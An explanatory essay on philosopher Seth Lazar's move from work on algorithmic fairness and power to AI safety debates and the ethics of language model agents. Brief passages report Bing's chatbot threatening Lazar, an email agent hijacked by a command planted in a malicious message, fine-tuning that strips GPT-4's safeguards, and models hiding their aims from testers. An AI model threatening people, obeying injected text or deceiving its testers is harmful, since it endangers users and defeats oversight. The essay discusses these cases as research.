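# Seth Lazar's move from algorithmic fairness and power to frontier AI ethics

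## What did Lazar work on before large language models?

Seth Lazar is a political philosopher who studies artificial intelligence (AI), especially the power it gives some people over others. He founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University (ANU) and moved to Johns Hopkins University in 2026. In 2023 he argued against making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, but by 2026 he was telling audiences not to downplay that risk. Whether he changed his mind depends a good deal on what he believed before 2023, when large language models (systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learn to produce language from huge amounts of text) came to dominate public argument about AI.

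### From war to machines

Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in English literature and an Oxford doctorate in political theory, finished in 2009, on war and the duties people owe to those close to them. For most of the next decade he wrote about the ethics of killing. His book *Sparing Civilians* (2016) defends the old rule that killing civilians in war is worse than killing soldiers. He also published a series of papers on risk, about how someone who accepts moral limits on the pursuit of good outcomes should act without knowing all the facts, as when a soldier cannot tell whether the person in his sights is a threat.

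Lazar turned to AI with Humanising Machine Intelligence, a project of philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists that he led from 2018 to 2021. ANU promised it more than $1.5 million a year for at least three years to design AI that represents "Australian values". Lazar said at the launch that Australians disagree about morality like everyone else, that they settle their disagreements through voting, public discussion and press scrutiny, and that the values in a machine should be "democratically legitimate" in the same way. He also warned that AI can replicate the injustice in its training data.

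Lazar soon spent more of his time on the worry about who chooses. In a 2024 podcast interview, Imbue's *Seth Lazar, Australian National University*, he recalled concluding that machine learning had done more than anything since "the invention of law" to extend what powerful people can do.

By 2022 the researchers who worried about AI had largely settled into two communities. The AI ethics community studies the fairness, accountability and transparency of systems in use, such as a hiring tool that gives women lower scores. Many of its members meet at FAccT, a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. The AI safety community tries to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control involving advanced AI, including systems not yet built. The two communities disagreed mostly over priorities. Many ethics researchers thought that talk of runaway machines drew money and attention away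 from people already harmed by algorithms. Many safety researchers expected far larger harms and thought that people had to prepare before those harms arrived. In the Imbue interview, Lazar said that the safety side's focus on extinction attracts people who want certainty, because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, and this lets them skip the harder questions about what we want from AI. That may explain some people's motives, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

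Lazar's own roles were in AI ethics. He was one of four chairs of the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES) in 2021 and one of four general chairs of FAccT in 2022. MINT Lab held its launch in April 2022.

### When a prediction is unjust

Lazar's main paper on algorithmic fairness, the study of when automated predictions and decisions treat people or groups unjustly, is *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), written with Jake Stone, a doctoral student in the lab. Lazar and Stone argue against two opposing views. Those they call maximalists want engineers to set aside abstract fairness criteria and help build a just society. Minimalists want engineers to make the model perform well and leave the social harms to policymakers. Lazar and Stone hold that a prediction is subject to its own moral standard, separate from the standards for any decision based on it.

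Under their principle, a model is unjust if its developers could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones.

Suppose developers are building a model that predicts from photographs which moles are cancerous. People with darker skin are the disadvantaged group, and the developers can build only the three versions below. All the figures are invented.

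| Version | Accuracy, lighter skin | Accuracy, darker skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: original | 95% | 80% |
| B: retrained on better photographs | 94% | 90% |
| C: retrained again | 84% | 91% |

Version A fails the test because switching to B would raise accuracy by ten points for one group and lower it by only one point for the other. Version B passes. It is still four points less accurate on darker skin, but the only way to raise that 90% is to switch to C, which would add one point for darker skin and subtract ten for lighter skin. That loss is disproportionate on any sensible reading. The principle therefore does not require equal accuracy, and Lazar and Stone do not specify how large a loss for one group is acceptable for a given gain for the other.

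If the clinic sends every patient to a dermatologist whatever the model predicts, nobody gets worse care. Lazar and Stone would still object to version A, though someone who judges models only by their effects would not. According to the lab's notice, MINT Lab's *'On the Site of Predictive Justice' published in Nous*, their thesis is that unequal performance can be grounds for criticising a model "independently of the downstream effects".

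Why would it be, if nobody is worse off? They answer that cameras, censuses and medical research have long treated advantaged people as the normal case and worked less well for everyone else. Unjust societies produce such representations of people, which then help to keep those societies unjust. Developers therefore have a reason to repair past neglect and a reason not to take part in the practice. The claim that these representations help to keep society unjust seems to me the most contestable step, since that is itself a downstream effect, though a diffuse one. The reason not to take part is less vulnerable to this objection.

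The cause of a gap matters as well. One serious case is exam-monitoring software that performs badly on dark skin because camera makers tuned their equipment to light skin. Lazar and Stone think a gap is less unjust when it has an innocent statistical cause. If one group has more borderline moles, for example, any model will make more mistakes about that group. They also agree that there is no predictive injustice in an idealised example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which nothing is at stake and there is no history of injustice behind the numbers. But they reply that such examples leave out the features that make real cases unjust. A state or a large technology company also does more wrong than a small contractor by endorsing the same flawed model.

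They also have a political reason for separating predictions from decisions. An engineer who quietly adjusts a model to bring about her own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. She should instead test the model across a range of reasonable thresholds (for example, the score at which the clinic would act) and let people with the authority to decide choose among them.

Before he turned to large language models, Lazar worked on fairness, but he worked more on power and legitimacy, so "from fairness to frontier AI" (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) is only partly accurate as a description of his path. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists lectures on legitimacy and explanation at ANU, MIT and Carnegie Mellon in 2019, but no talk on predictive justice before 2022. The research fellowship he took up in April 2022, worth just over A$1 million, was for work on legitimate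 power. This emphasis is consistent with his work with Stone, in which they acknowledge that just outcomes and just procedures matter more than just predictions.

### Power, and what it takes to justify it

Lazar set out the basic theory in "Power and AI", a 2022 handbook chapter that he later revised as *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024). *Automatic Authorities* defines power over someone as the ability to significantly affect that person's interests, options, or beliefs and desires, without the person being able to do the same in return. In Lazar's example, Alice tries to get corporate secrets out of Bob. If she breaks his arm, she damages his interests directly. If she threatens to have it broken unless he talks, she changes his options, because he can no longer stay silent and unharmed. If she shows him evidence that leaking would benefit the public, she affects his beliefs and desires.

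Power is more worrying the more A can do to B, the more of B's life A can reach, and the more people are in B's position. Software tends to increase all three. A lender whose software disables a car after one missed payment has more power over the driver than a lender who must chase the debt. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, lets the head of one private company influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, no single official could do that without going through legislatures or courts. In "What's Wrong with Automated Influence" (2021), a paper on targeted advertising and similar techniques, Lazar and Claire Benn argued that persuasion can manipulate a population even if it barely affects any one person.

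Some of this power amounts to governing. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works. Meta did all three when it put a four-foot boundary around the avatars in its virtual world, Horizons, to stop users from groping one another. The company chose a norm and wrote it into the software, which enforced the norm by making it impossible to break.

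Lazar thinks power always raises an objection that good results alone cannot remove, though he does not think power is bad as such. If A has power over B, B is at risk of wrongful interference even while A behaves well, and the two do not stand as equals. If A holds such power over a whole society, its members are not deciding together how to live. Governing power therefore needs justification for its ends, its procedures and who holds it. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" questions.

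Failures of procedure and of authority can occur separately. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices telling them to repay benefits. An elected government was in charge, but the system averaged people's incomes under a rule that, in Lazar's words, "it had no business applying". Proper procedure would have meant clear public rules, consistent treatment, a chance to contest the result, and a way to remove officials who persistently got it wrong.

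The contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic illustrate the question of authority. To work well on most phones, the apps needed a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar argues that this decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

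Someone who thinks that competence confers the right to rule will reject this complaint, and Lazar offers little argument against that view. In the paper on explanation, he says outright that he assumes authority to govern comes from democratic authorisation. He does argue that if the public authorises power, the public must be able to check it. He imagines a town that uses a secret program to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the names. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. You cannot tell a constable from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

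He derives from this a duty to explain automated decisions, which the people in power owe mainly to the political community and only partly to the individual whose loan or visa is at stake. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), by other researchers, treats this shift from the individual to the community as what distinguishes his account. The explanation has to let a reasonably competent citizen see which rules the system applied, what data it learned from, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and who was responsible, but it need not cover every technical detail.

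Lazar argues that the case for putting accuracy above explanation is weaker for bail than for medicine. Most patients would take a drug that works over one that doctors can explain, but doctors can test drugs in randomised trials, and their interests broadly match their patients'. A tool that advises judges on bail lacks both safeguards. Once a judge detains a defendant, nobody can find out what he would have done if released. I find this convincing for bail. It also implies, as Lazar acknowledges, that opacity is easier to accept wherever people can measure results well and have reason to trust whoever runs the system.

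### The Algorithmic City

Lazar set out the theory most fully in his 2023 Tanner Lectures on AI and Human Values at Stanford. In *Lecture I*, the written version of "Governing the Algorithmic City", Lazar (2024) turns from automated decisions in general to the systems people now use to deal with one another, such as social media, search engines, marketplaces and messaging apps. He calls the resulting network of relationships the "Algorithmic City". A judge's risk score falls outside it because the score informs the judge but doesn't connect people to one another.

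Lazar compares ordinary law to the banks of a river, because it sets limits from outside and people can break it and take the consequences. He compares a platform to the bonds between the water's molecules, because it makes up the relationship itself and so determines what the people in it can do. Go-betweens have always had some of this power. Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* watches and adapts to each person he comes between, but he can manage only a few at a time. Language and social norms shape everyone's relationships, but nobody can change them at will. Platforms combine Iago's adaptability with the reach of language, which is why Mark Zuckerberg could alter what billions of people saw by changing Facebook's news feed.

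This is a problem for political philosophers, who have mostly asked what gives a state the right to make laws and coerce people. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual society whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there can commit theft or assault, so there is no law to obey and nobody to punish. The question of who has the right to run the society still plainly arises, which it would not if authority were only a matter of coercion and obedience. Lazar infers that theories of authority should be about the right to govern, of which coercion is only one part.

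He does not want to abolish the platforms' power, because people will not give up services that benefit them so much and someone has to stop users from abusing one another. A platform run with liberty and equality in mind could even improve social arrangements that are otherwise very hard to change. But good conduct does not determine who should be in charge. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, often reaches reasonable decisions by impeccable procedures, but Lazar thinks it still lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

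Lazar kept revising these texts after ChatGPT appeared, and the theory needed little adjustment to cover chatbots. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly by having a model rank answers against a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. The early list was full of overlaps and conflicts and had no order of priority, so the model had to interpret much of it. Lazar concludes that both Anthropic and Claude are exercising power over Claude's users. AI companies call such training alignment, meaning that it makes a system behave as it should. In his view, they were at best working on the "what" question, while settling "how" and "who" by themselves and largely in private.

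## What did Lazar argue about AI safety in 2023, and how was it received?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. On 30 May Lazar published an essay against the statement with Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an AI teaching and research group, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. By July Lazar had turned to the question of what AI safety research should include and who should decide.

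### The case against the extinction statement

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) begin by arguing that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to cause the same harm, and at a much earlier stage, than the autonomous machine suggested by the phrase "risk from AI". For example, anyone who fears that an AI will design a deadly virus should first fear a person who uses AI to design one.

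Lazar and his co-authors also worry that the industry leaders who signed the statement would gain power from the rules they had proposed against future rogue systems. The essay argues that the greatest dangers from technology have historically come from people who used their control of it to gather power and wealth, and that these leaders were in the best position to do so. It warns against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". The argument applies Lazar's earlier concern with algorithmic power to the companies building the largest models.

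Lazar and colleagues' argument is mostly about timing. A global priority should be urgent as well as important, and in 2023 the world already faced a pandemic, a war that made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and a changing climate. They therefore put a dilemma to the signatories. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments, and the researchers should demand that such systems be eliminated. If the signatories don't believe this, they must think that runaway AI is some way off and needs a scientific advance nobody can anticipate. Lazar and colleagues attribute the second view to most of the signatories.

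On that view, the harms AI already causes should come first, along with growing inequality and the loss of freedom to governments and companies, because people can reduce these without waiting for an unpredictable discovery. The essay also questions why anyone would trust us to handle future systems if we neglect the present ones. It recommends institutions that deal with current risks and can adapt as people learn about new ones. It also questions whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like AI", which is more radical than anything in the statement.

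Lazar and colleagues accept that the progress of 2023 may have raised the probability that a future AI system will wipe out humanity. They want extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it, and they endorse precautions against dangers that have not yet appeared. Their ranking of the risks depends heavily on a forecast of when dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who came to expect them within a few years could reject the ranking and still accept almost everything else in the essay.

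### The reply from the safety side

A rebuttal, *Yes, avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority*, soon appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Its author mentions interviewing experts for a podcast with the same name as the *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show with Soroush Pour*, so the author is apparently Pour, a technologist then on sabbatical to study the question. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work.

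Pour first argues that extinction is final, while people can recover from inequality or concentrated power, so those harms belong in a lower category. This answers the essay's claim that other AI risks are "as important". It is a much weaker reply to the argument about timing, because how bad an outcome is doesn't determine how soon anyone has to act. Taken to its limit, Pour's argument would rank any threat to human survival, however improbable, above every other problem. Some concentrations of power might also be permanent.

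Pour then appeals to forecasts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI within a decade, Hinton within twenty years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI in the first half of the century. These forecasts are for AGI, not for a disaster, and twenty years is arguably still "a way off". But they weaken the essay's premise that AGI depends on a discovery nobody can foresee, since a person who expects AGI within ten years presumably doesn't believe that.

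Pour's best point, which gets only a few lines, is that many people who have studied the problem think it extremely hard, so waiting until the danger is close could mean starting too late. This exposes a gap in the dilemma, which doesn't cover someone who thinks there is a modest chance of catastrophe in twenty years. Whether that person should act now depends on how long the preparations take. The work is urgent today if good safeguards need twenty years of research, but it can wait if they need only two.

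Pour says the companies don't simply stop because none of them can solve the problem alone, and if one stopped, a less careful competitor would take the lead. Pour favours an international solution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The argument about competitors explains how a chief executive could sign the statement sincerely and go on building. It only partly answers Lazar and colleagues, who said that executives with such fears should hand their systems to governments, which differs from switching them off and letting rivals take the lead.

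Pour also defends the signatories' motives, noting that Hinton had left a well-paid job at Google to speak out and that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had discussed the subject in his doctoral dissertation. This is a fair reply to the suggestion of self-interest, but it doesn't resolve the worry about entrenchment, since sincere people can also support rules that leave a few companies in charge.

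### "AI safety on whose terms?"

In July Lazar returned to the subject in *Science*, writing with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy who had led its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) begin by noting that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and was planning a summit. Research priorities were taking shape quickly, and Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions.

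Lazar and Alondra Nelson called for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety, which means studying an AI system together with the people, companies and institutions around it. In a notice on the MINT Lab's website, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar contrasts this with a "narrow technical approach".

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model will help criminals break into computer networks. Engineers can test the model and train it to refuse. But they can't learn from these tests whether the company would delay a profitable release after a bad result, or whether anyone outside the company could find out about that result, because those things depend on incentives, law and who has power over whom.

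The approach also widens what counts as a failure of safety. The *Science* editorial warns that people use unchecked digital technologies to gain power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy (quoted in Albergotti 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). On this view, safety includes protecting those values, and a company that defines safety for itself decides for everyone else which values count. The editorial's title is thus a version of the "who" question that Lazar had been asking about platforms.

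Lazar and Nelson write that "only" a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. In November, Lazar described this approach as combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power, so the claim is less dismissive of technical research than it sounds. Many safety researchers could accept this and still disagree with him about how to divide funding. If the hardest problem is a model that hides its aims from its testers, most of the effort might still belong in technical work.

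That autumn, Lazar also wrote an essay with Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another Princeton computer scientist, about which kinds of harm model alignment can protect against.

### Two communities in one room

On 16 and 17 November 2023, the MINT Lab and two Stanford centres brought together researchers from the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report on the talks and the arguments that followed.

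One talk included an ethical conclusion drawn from a safety theorem. The theorem, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Simon Zhuang, concerns an agent who cares about several independent things but can tell a machine to pursue only some of them. Under mild assumptions, if the machine optimises for long enough, the result becomes arbitrarily bad by the agent's own standards, because the machine keeps sacrificing the things it wasn't told to pursue for small gains in the others.

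Hadfield-Menell then let each of those things stand for a different person's interest. A delivery app that counts the satisfaction of customers and restaurants, but not the safety of its riders, will keep trading the riders' safety for speed. The system harms the people left out, rather than just denying them the benefits. So an argument that safety researchers already accept gives them a reason to include more people. Some in the audience doubted how well the formal assumptions fit real systems. If the interests are not independent, the conclusion may not follow.

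Two AI companies presented attempts at such inclusion. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described asking about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and to propose their own. A model trained on the public's list performed as well as one trained on the company's list and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Participants asked whether the project favoured majority views, because it kept only rules that enough people agreed on.

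Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind had instead run discussion groups with members of four groups marginalised in the United States. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. The audience asked whether a leading AI company could make its own rules legitimate by organising the consultation, especially when its researchers still drafted the final list. Lazar makes much the same objection to Facebook's Oversight Board.

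According to Valenzuela and Harding, Lazar noted that President Biden's recent executive order on AI took an existential risk approach (one concerned with threats to humanity's survival or future), and that this could help with the factions in the field. Six months earlier, he had opposed making extinction a global priority. The two positions are compatible, but his tone had become more conciliatory.

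*Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, an account by the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the workshop's Stanford hosts, quotes Lazar calling the workshop "proof positive" that technical and social research belong together. The workshop did show that some people from both communities would spend two days talking. But they had accepted an invitation to a workshop on sociotechnical safety, so their interest is little evidence of what colleagues who stayed away thought.

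In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) cite Lazar and Nelson for the idea of treating AI as part of a larger social system, though most of their proposals came from discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They suggest studying AI accidents in context, working out who should be legally liable for harm, and finding out what support whistleblowers in AI companies need. The group includes established safety researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger. Their participation is better evidence than the citation that safety researchers were interested, but that interest can't all be credited to the editorial.

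Lazar also raised money for the programme. His curriculum vitae lists 2024 grants of US$500,000 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and US$480,000 from a Survival and Flourishing fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Some funders of safety research evidently thought his work worth supporting a year after the extinction essay. They may not have agreed with the essay, and two grants are little evidence of what safety researchers in general thought.

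That August the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University appointed Lazar as an adviser for a year to help build sociotechnical AI safety as a field. In the institute's *Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor* (2024), he describes work that must "look somewhat over the horizon, without becoming wholly absorbed in more distant risks". This modestly extends the May essay's advice to concentrate on existing systems and their immediate successors.

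### What should "safety" mean?

By early 2024 many people were using "AI safety" for everything from human extinction to biased image generators. Albergotti, of the news outlet Semafor, collected objections to this broad use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for well over a decade, wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly, because they are different problems. He also suspected that researchers on bias were widening the term to end work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, asked people to say which danger they meant.

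Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American agency for workplace safety also taking on discrimination, retraining for laid-off workers and carbon emissions. He argued that no organisation could do all of that, and that political fights over one part could damage the rest. Nelson replied that early work on safe algorithms had always defined safety broadly and that the British government had narrowed the meaning. She may be right about the history, and researchers may be right to see the problems as related, but a single agency could still need a narrower remit. Albergotti's article attributes the *Science* editorial to Nelson and never mentions Lazar, so it is more a part of the wider dispute than a response to Lazar's work.

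The same is true of an objection from the opposite direction, Brian Chen's *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was responding to Biden's executive order and to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris applied "AI safety" to the full range of harms. He feared that the term would turn demands for justice into paperwork.

Chen took his precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promoted a "right to safety" to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined it as freedom from "lawless violence". This definition made police violence look legitimate when officers followed procedure. Reformers improved the procedures while the prisons grew. Chen thought activists might likewise end up checking audits and risk reports, with no way to challenge an industry built on surveillance and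 workers with little power.

Lazar and Nelson had tried to make power part of the meaning of safety, which makes it somewhat harder for governments to adopt the broad term while ignoring the politics, though they still can. Chen seems to have liked the approach itself. In *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, Chen and Metcalf (2024) tell policymakers that safety depends on labour practices, bureaucracy and power as well as engineering. Data & Society's reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, puts Lazar and Nelson's editorial first.

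Some of the dispute is about who currently defines "safety". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) borrows a distinction from the theory of justice. People can share a concept, such as justice, but hold competing conceptions of what it requires. Critics of the AI safety community may likewise object to its picture of AGI and humanity's future without objecting to safety, and they can then offer a better conception of safety.

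The fullest defence of the broad meaning came two years after the editorial, in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). The paper counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini are philosophers at Stanford and Rutgers. They list no affiliation with the MINT Lab, but both have ties to Lazar's programme. They thank him for detailed comments, Harding co-wrote the Stanford workshop report, and Kirk-Giannini helped to write the research agenda.

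They judge a definition by whether it explains what holds the field together and whether it helps to reduce harm. They argue that limiting safety to future catastrophes explains the field poorly, because most technical safety research studies existing models. The same kind of flaw can also cause both small and large harms. A language model writes hate speech and gives instructions for making a bomb because its training data contained both.

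On the second test, they compare two imagined research communities. They argue that a community that funds whatever most reduces harm should do better than one that puts future catastrophes first by definition. Work on catastrophe would still come first if it did the most good, though they suspect that it wouldn't. This argument is less convincing because they stipulate that the first community chooses projects on their merits, which a definition can't guarantee. The comparison assumes away the problems with budgets and public support that Yudkowsky and Albergotti worried a broad label would cause.

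Even this broad definition leaves out much of what Lazar had spent years on. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite him in saying that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm. They count distortions of democracy and private concentrations of power as safety problems when the aim is to prevent harm. But Lazar also objected to companies that govern people well without any right to do so, an objection that would hold even if nobody were harmed.

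## What is "frontier AI ethics"?

In February 2024 the online magazine Aeon published an essay in which Lazar tried to move beyond the dispute between critics of AI's present harms and people who fear it will cause human extinction. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), the lightly updated academic version, is about language model agents, systems in which a large language model uses tools and takes sequences of actions towards a goal without step-by-step supervision. Lazar wanted philosophers to work out how such agents would probably affect society over the next five to ten years, while people could still influence the outcome.

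### What he grants each side

Lazar thinks critics who focus on AI's present harms have "a strong empirical case". AI companies profit from the creative work of millions of people and rely on questionable labour practices, and their models reinforce stereotypes and fill the internet with rubbish. But he objects that these critics see nothing new in language models. He was blunter earlier, in *Ethics for Generative Agents* (2023), a lecture handout he kept revising, where he says that calling a chatbot "glorified autocomplete" ignores everything developers do after the first stage of training.

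Lazar first gave that lecture in Oxford, a week after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had invited him to join a kidnapping plot and threatened to kill him. He concluded that simulated agency can be just as dangerous as real agency, though he didn't think the chatbot was becoming conscious.

He concedes less to people who fear extinction. They often start from the claim that machine intelligence has no upper limit in principle, and extrapolate from a few years of progress. He also complains, as he did in the May 2023 essay, that they are vague about which systems they fear. But he accepts that the next generation of models might make possible autonomous cyber attackers more dangerous than any before them, which he says would be "pretty catastrophic" even though it wouldn't be the rogue AI of science fiction.

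### How an agent works

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, then trains it on examples of helpful answers. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and uses its scores to train the first. In the variant that Anthropic uses with its constitution, another AI picks the better answer.

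Tools turn the model into an agent. Programmers write text that calls other programs, and language models are good at imitating what people do with text, so developers can train them to make such calls. Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest train to a conference. The model can work through the task without anyone approving each step. It writes a search request, reads the results, and passes the fares to a calculator, because it is prone to arithmetic errors. It stores what it has found in an external memory, then compares the result with the goal and decides whether to search again or buy the ticket.

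Lazar did not think existing models could plan well enough to do this reliably when the stakes were high. "We're not there yet," he wrote in the Aeon version, *Frontier AI ethics*, which calls the systems "generative agents". But billions of dollars and many of the best researchers were going into the problem, so he expected highly autonomous agents in the near to medium term.

### Can an agent learn to behave?

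Before ChatGPT, companies that opened a language model to the public tended to withdraw it within days, because people got it to produce hateful text. Feedback training changed this, which Lazar regards as a real achievement. But he also thinks a safer chatbot may do more harm in total, because far more people will use it. He draws on an argument from the ethics of war that weapons that comply better with the laws of war may lead to more innocent deaths, because they remove a reason not to fight.

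He doubts that the same training will work as well for agents. When a model writes an answer, the rater judges what the developer wants to improve. An agent also acts, and a rater who approves the wording of a plan hasn't judged what happens when the agent carries it out. An agent's mistakes will also do more harm. And the training is brittle. Researchers had already shown that a little extra training could strip the safeguards from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

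Lazar's more hopeful argument starts from what people need to behave well: moral concepts, a sensible way of organising them, the motivation to act on them, and enough self-control to follow through. Until recently, machines lacked moral concepts.

To see whether they still did, he told ChatGPT to pretend to be an assistance robot that sees a woman leaving a supermarket with several shopping bags and reaching for a small child's hand as they approach the car park. ChatGPT replied that she might struggle to hold both the child and the shopping, and that the child would later need a seat belt. It said the robot should respect her wishes if she declined help. It also recommended carrying the bags rather than holding the child's hand, on the grounds that hand-holding is intimate and it matters that the mother guides her child herself.

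Lazar calls this evidence anecdotal, and his description had already picked out the bags, the child and the car park. Noticing such details is a good part of moral competence. Still, the answer about hand-holding goes beyond anything in the prompt. MINT Lab has since developed more systematic tests of moral competence.

This matters for alignment because of the fear behind Hadfield-Menell's theorem, that a machine will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out. An agent that understands which sacrifices are reasonable can be told to make only those and to check with its user when unsure, roughly as people instruct a human assistant. It could also justify a decision by first naming the morally relevant features of the situation, whereas earlier systems could only predict what survey respondents would say.

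The argument does not show that models meet the third requirement, motivation, since an agent may know what cheating is and cheat anyway. Lazar claims only that models have met the first requirement, so the approach is promising but developers still have most of the work to do.

### Friends, filters and butlers

Lazar expected AI companions to be the first change to spread. A companion that is always available and remembers everything its user has told it might be good for mental health, and might strengthen the user's other friendships. He thinks disgust is a poor reason to stop consenting adults from having one. But such intimacy is also useful to anyone who wants to manipulate or radicalise people one at a time, which is expensive to do with human recruiters. The company that hosts the companion holds the power. Someone who has confided in one since her teens could have to keep paying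 a subscription to avoid losing a friend, or a new owner could instruct every companion to nudge its user towards the owner's politics.

Lazar adds that an agent can never be a real friend because it learned to predict the next piece of text and so has "no mind, no self". Leiter Reports' *"Frontiers" of AI ethics* (2024), a post on a widely read philosophy blog, picked out this passage and praised Lazar as someone who "clearly knows a lot about AI". But the inference is too quick, because the way a developer trains a system doesn't settle what forms inside it. Earlier in the same essay, Lazar treats it as an open question whether models have an internal representation of morality. He is more careful when he says that a simulated good is worth less than the real thing, presenting this as a conviction that still needs a theory.

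The second change concerns attention. The systems that choose what people see on social media need constant data on behaviour, infer what people like from what they click, and belong to companies with little reason to serve their users. Lazar proposes "Attention Guardians", agents that read posts themselves and ask their users what they want to see. A man who always clicks on celebrity quarrels but wishes he didn't could tell his agent so. Once trained, language models can work without fresh surveillance, so Lazar compares them to engines that burn fossil fuel, and today's recommenders to vampires, which must feed on the living.

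Lazar would even let a guardian be "modestly paternalistic" if it were open about this. An agent that decides what someone reads can also shape what that person believes, so the proposal depends on the agent being independent of the platforms. Lazar expected the big platforms to keep such agents out, so the agents would have to start on open networks such as Mastodon.

The third role is the "universal intermediary", an agent between a person and all of her digital technology. Anyone could then get a computer to do what only programmers can make it do now. The main danger in 2024 was that models did not clearly distinguish their user's instructions from the material they were reading. An assistant that sorts email might therefore obey a command in a malicious message and forward everything to a stranger. If the user has to approve every action, the assistant saves her little work.

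Whoever shapes such an intermediary would govern its users more completely than any platform does today. Lazar thinks that if people could instead run capable agents on their own machines, they could govern much of their digital lives themselves, though they would still have to coordinate with one another.

### Whose agent is it?

Lazar returned to this question the following year with Sayash Kapoor and Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent by whom they serve. A platform agent belongs to a company such as Google or Amazon, or to one that wants to join them, such as OpenAI. It acts in the company's interest when it mediates between its user and everyone else. An agent advocate represents its user, as a lawyer represents a client, and runs on the user's own device or in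 an encrypted private cloud.

When a user wants a hotel room, the platform agent can favour hotels that advertise or share revenue with its owner, and a user who has stopped doing her own research will hardly notice. The advocate can search every site and perhaps deal directly with the hotel's agent. Kapoor and colleagues also expect platform agents to manipulate individuals more effectively than targeted advertising does, because an agent might have as much information about its user as a close friend has.

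They think platform agents will win by default. The platforms already have the users and the data on how those users work. They have spent billions on models and need a return, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Most rivals would rather take Google's position than abolish it. Users may well choose the convenient option, and after a few years, switching would mean giving up an agent with intimate knowledge of them and starting again with one that has none.

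Companies have much weaker incentives to offer advocates. A small company with no hope of becoming a platform might sell them for profit, but the same motive could later lead it to act against its users. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want governments to fund capable open models and affordable computing power, so that advocates don't depend on a rival's permission. They want competition regulators to stop platforms from shutting agents out, and want people to be able to take their data when they switch. They also propose shared technical standards, including credentials that link each agent to someone accountable for it, and clearinghouses that check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

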